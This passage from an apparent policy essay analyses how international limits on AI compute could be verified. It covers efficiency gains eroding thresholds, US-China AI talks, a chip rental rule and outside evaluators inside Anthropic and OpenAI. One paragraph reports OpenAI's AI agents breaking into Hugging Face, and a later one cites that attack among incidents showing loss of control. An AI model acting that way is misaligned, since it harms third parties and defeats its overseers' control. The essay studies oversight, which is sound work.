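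The history of arms control suggests that the loop is a real danger but not inevitable. American officials reduced their demands for inspection in the test-ban talks, and again in the talks on intermediate-range missiles once they considered what Soviet inspectors might see. When each side must admit the other's inspectors, both have a reason to moderate their demands. Politicians whose real aim was to prevent an agreement would have less reason to do so.

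### How quickly a fixed limit loses its meaning

A limit on computing only indirectly limits what AI systems can do. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need less computing to reach the same capability, so a training run that obeys the limit may produce a model the limit was meant to prevent.

Estimates of the speed of this change vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the gain in efficiency at roughly two to six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of about six. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 tests. To find out how much capability extra computing buys, they compared models of different sizes within three families, each trained by a single method. They then estimated that better methods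 alone raised capability by 0.297 units a year, while multiplying computing by *e* (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168 units. The yearly saving is therefore

*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Results from the three families differed widely, at about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range was 1 to 50. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 from several studies.

The next table assumes a fixed limit of 10^26 operations and compares threefold and sixfold annual gains. The middle columns give the computing a developer would have needed at signing to match a run at the limit. The last two give the number of H100 chips that could produce the originally forbidden capability in 290 days.

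| Years after signing | Run at the limit is worth, at 3× | At 6× | Chips needed, at 3× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 370 | 46 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^29 | 41 | 1 or 2 |

After three years, a run at the limit would be worth 27 times as much at the slower rate and 216 times as much at the faster one. Violators would also be harder to find, because the number of chips needed would fall to 1,000, too few for satellites to identify reliably, after about two years at the slower rate and after 15 months at the faster one. Better chips would bring both dates forward.

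These rates may not continue under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Developers were using about four times as much computing each year, so some of the apparently steady progress in methods may have come from larger training runs. If so, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency, and the table overstates the problem. That conclusion rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

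The obvious reply is to lower the limit as efficiency improves, as Barnett proposes, but nobody knows how fast to lower it. If the parties lowered the limit threefold every year and the true gain was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. If they lowered it sixfold every year and the true gain was threefold, it would be eight times too low by then and would catch a lot of harmless work. A lower limit also makes inspection more expensive. And unless the parties agreed on a formula at the start, they would argue again at each revision about what counts as adequate.

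Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into more efficient methods. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. He notes that relatively few people can advance the field, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its secret laboratories. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve much less.

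An agreement that provides only warning, like Daley's, would be less vulnerable. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and will probably keep producing the strongest models. At the slower rate of improvement, a state secretly using a tenth of the leader's computing would take about two years to match the leader's present model, and by then the leader would probably have a stronger one. At the faster rate it would take 15 months, so even this kind of agreement protects less when methods improve quickly.

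### More computing at the time of use

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem or make many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5 per cent of the time. If its attempts are independent and it can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts raise its chance of success to 64 per cent without further training.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a distinct loophole in which a model trained below a threshold can then perform like one trained above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in its original training. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgment that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

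Barnett's partial answer is that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses an enormous amount of computing, its owner will need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be monitoring. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used models as well as how developers trained them. *Beyond Training* gives a reason to doubt that this would last, since better methods also reduce the computing needed to run models. A rule that identified dangerous use by the amount of computing involved would go out of date, as a training limit does.

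### Models that no one can recall

A government that discovers a secret missile factory can demand that the missiles be destroyed and send inspectors to watch. A trained AI model, however, is a set of files that can be copied quickly. The most capable openly released models take up about one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy in a little over two hours. Training normally creates many copies on different machines. Barnett writes that even if a developer deleted them all, other states would have no reliable way to confirm it.

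Daley concludes that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning". He wants chips to report on their work during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and escalating penalties, such as stricter inspection followed by loss of market access. These would help with a run that takes ten months, but for a two-week run governments would also need the lower inspection threshold or the prearranged response discussed earlier.

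Barnett expects that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would also be worried enough to punish a violator. This is plausible, but Britain and France had strong reasons to fear German rearmament and did very little about it.

Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it. If a dangerous model were copied, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters. He therefore thinks it is far cheaper to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

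### Would a lead last?

The objection about late warning is most serious if whoever builds a powerful enough system first can stay ahead permanently. Daley accepts that his agreement would not work in that case. The leader would gain nothing by warning its rivals in time for them to catch up.

This matters more the more the leader values a lasting monopoly. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of one, and that giving its rivals warning would cut the chance to 10 per cent. If a monopoly is worth 100 to the leader, joining the agreement lowers its expected gain by 20, so it should join only if protection from being surprised by a rival is worth more than that. If a monopoly is worth only 20, joining lowers its expected gain by 4.

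The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring a smaller military advantage than many people assume. AGI usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. To change this, Fearon writes, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

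He considers both unlikely. A successful first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An attack with 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would have only a 37 per cent chance of succeeding overall. The defender could also hide its weapons, add decoys or find other ways to deliver them. A country with AGI might become much richer and fight better with conventional weapons, but it still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

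If Fearon is right, a state that learns late of its rival's success has more time than the objection assumes, and the leading state gives up less by accepting limits. But his argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. He also expects AGI to help small groups acquire biological or chemical weapons, and says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. Secure nuclear forces would not help much against either danger. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts, so a state that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might still attack first.

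Vaynman and Volpe, in their 2025 essay for the collection, question whether states are racing for a weapon. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which improved many existing weapons and civilian products. On this view, states compete mainly over how well they use AI, and there is no single finishing line. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and that commercial developers will make most breakthroughs public. These assumptions are forecasts.

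They still reject ordinary arms control for AI because they think inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Instead, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable digital marks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to buy the technology.

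Such a cartel might be easier to form than a treaty, but it would need verification too. Its members would have to let others audit their military systems, which are probably the ones they most want to hide. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe set conditions similar to Daley's, requiring that a secret lead be short and give only a limited advantage. If either condition fails, the temptation to cheat may be too great for anyone to join. Their proposal doesn't limit AI itself, but a lasting lead could still make it unworkable.

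### Objections that better design could meet

One way to sort these objections is to ask which would remain if a monitoring system detected every violation immediately and revealed nothing else. Daley's loop would never start, because monitoring would expose no secrets and leave no doubts to exploit. Dodge and Hochberg's concern that China would cheat undetected would no longer apply. These objections are to the designs now available, and engineers can at least try to meet them.

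Other objections would remain. A state that led in AI and expected its advantage to last would still refuse to sign, and one that wanted to overturn the existing order might still prefer to race. Even perfect warning of a violation would be of little use to governments unwilling to respond. These objections count against any agreement limiting AI, however well designed, while those aims and attitudes persist.

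Even perfect monitoring would not fix threshold decay, because the problem is in the rule itself. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the parties can probably keep up by revising the limit. If it improves 50-fold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the number of chips needed would fall from the 10,000 in the table to four within two years, and no limit based on computing could last. States would then have to regulate what people do with AI instead of how much computing they use to build it. They would have to do the same if someone had already trained and copied a dangerous model, because a limit on training would not remove the copies.

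## Whether governments and AI companies accept being checked

Jervis thought inspection could help two states only if each would cooperate when it expected the other to. A government or company gives some evidence of whether it meets that condition by what it lets outsiders see. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI accidents and to hold talks, but they had not announced any agreement to let either send inspectors to the other's data centres. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to admit outside evaluators but kept considerable control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

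### The incident channel and the dialogue

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met for three days in Washington in September 2026. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

The American and Chinese written accounts of the talks, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange in November. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but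 the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need a single definition of the systems it covered.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the two governments have met for the dialogue since. Trump and Xi were expecting to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

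An alert after an accident could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack unless Washington had quickly and honestly explained what happened. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks that incident alerts, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups are the most practical subjects for the United States and China to start with.

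But the party concerned sends the alert, so the channel can't reveal anything that party wants to hide. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China has a secret training programme, and a year passes without an alert. China wouldn't have reported the programme, so a year without an alert is about as likely with it as without it, and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. If inspectors with a 60 per cent chance of finding such a programme had looked and found nothing, the estimate would fall to 0.12/0.82, or about 15 per cent.

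The channel may fail to carry warnings even about accidents. A state that lost control of a model in a secret programme could not warn others without revealing the programme, and a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. Under New START, each party also reported on itself, but inspections backed up the notifications.

### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

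Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a different account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The accounts are compatible, but Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, while Xinhua described a proposal by Xi about AI in general.

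Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of having a person involved in any military decision, then of having one involved in any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first version but perhaps not the second. A written text might have settled which version the leaders meant.

Either version would be very hard to inspect, because inspectors would need to see how a country's command systems work in a crisis. The word "involved" is also vague, since it would cover an officer who approved each of a machine's recommendations within two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

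Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with China and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He may object to international bodies but not to rules he negotiates with Xi himself. If so, he would reject an AI equivalent of the IAEA for now, but might accept the joint secretariat that Daley proposes.

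### The rule on rented chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States published a new restriction on China's access to computing power. American rules already limited exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

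A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit applies worldwide and equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the working speed used earlier for H100s, 750 chips would need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26. A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by spreading one run over several sites, because data centres that share a workload count together.

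The rule also creates a kind of monitoring, because suppliers have to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide this information and the supplier sells anyway, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, which puts the supplier in legal trouble. A data centre that stays silent may therefore lose its supply of chips, while a government loses nothing by staying silent under the incident channel.

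The records could help the United States trace chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, but they will show little about chips inside China. China did not consent to this arrangement and receives nothing in return, so it is not inspection of China.

### How chip controls affect China's willingness

No Chinese official has linked export controls to inspectors in the statements discussed here, so the effect of the controls has to be inferred. China's Foreign Ministry came closest on 14 September, when Reuters asked about American calls to slow AI development. A spokesman answered that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao, in The Indian Express, reads this as a response to the American framing of the issue, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down.

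Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Beijing reason for suspicion by combining his proposal for slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its competitive effects as well as its benefits for safety.

Inspection would raise the same suspicion. Inspectors would need a list of the chips in Chinese data centres. American officials could also learn from it which smuggled chips had arrived and how many Chinese-made chips were in use, and could then tighten their controls. Bessent is responsible for the AI dialogue with China, and his department, the Treasury, directed the new chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint. China would therefore have good reason to ask what the Treasury would do with the information.

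Export controls on chips could also make China more willing to accept inspection, if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for access. The 2015 agreement with Iran similarly traded relief from sanctions for limits and inspection. Suppose that, on a common scale, China puts the harm from secrets exposed by inspection at 6 and the benefit of better American chips at 10. It should accept the offer, unless its own chip industry improves until American chips are worth only 4.

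The United States doesn't seem to be making such an offer. Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. He also said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was developing its own chips. He thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, relaxing the controls on chips of this quality would already be less of an incentive for China than it once was.

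China accepts some inspection of AI developers. Its binding rules let regulators examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. Official guidance also names some of the dangers that worry American researchers, such as models that improve themselves or deceive the people testing them. But Zhao notes that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training. Accepting a foreign evaluator in that role would be a much larger step than accepting a Chinese regulator.

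### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the United States, companies have moved faster than the government. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories, with the same access to models during training that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI later joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House accord that promises independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is looser than Amodei's proposal, because a company can have its models evaluated without letting anyone observe their training.

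Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

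OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators on 16 November. Their access is narrower than an employee's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own as not comparable.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams; under way since October | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
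| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved models from one large training run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, after redactions |
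| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The limits on conversations with staff may matter most. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company can keep a secret more easily when fewer people are free to report it, and it is unlikely to approve employees it expects to complain.

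Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI approves the members of some evaluation teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm the point. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired think it is retreating from Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

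### Who could act on a finding

METR had also spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published the results in November. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* says METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping to build them. METR also identified three models that Anthropic had finished training in the previous six months but not released, which outsiders could not have discovered by testing the company's public products.

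Anthropic shared more information with METR than first planned, but it withheld from the public some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the results had already crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote that policy and applies it itself.

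Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR's announced powers are to inspect and publish. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organisation under review. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

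Governments can use information that becomes public to take AI companies to court. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company for an accident, but it may take far longer than training a model.

A rival state would get even less from these evaluations. Chinese officials can read METR's published report, but they cannot see the removed passages and have no say in who the evaluators are. They would have to trust the word of an American nonprofit, working inside an American company, that nothing important was missing.
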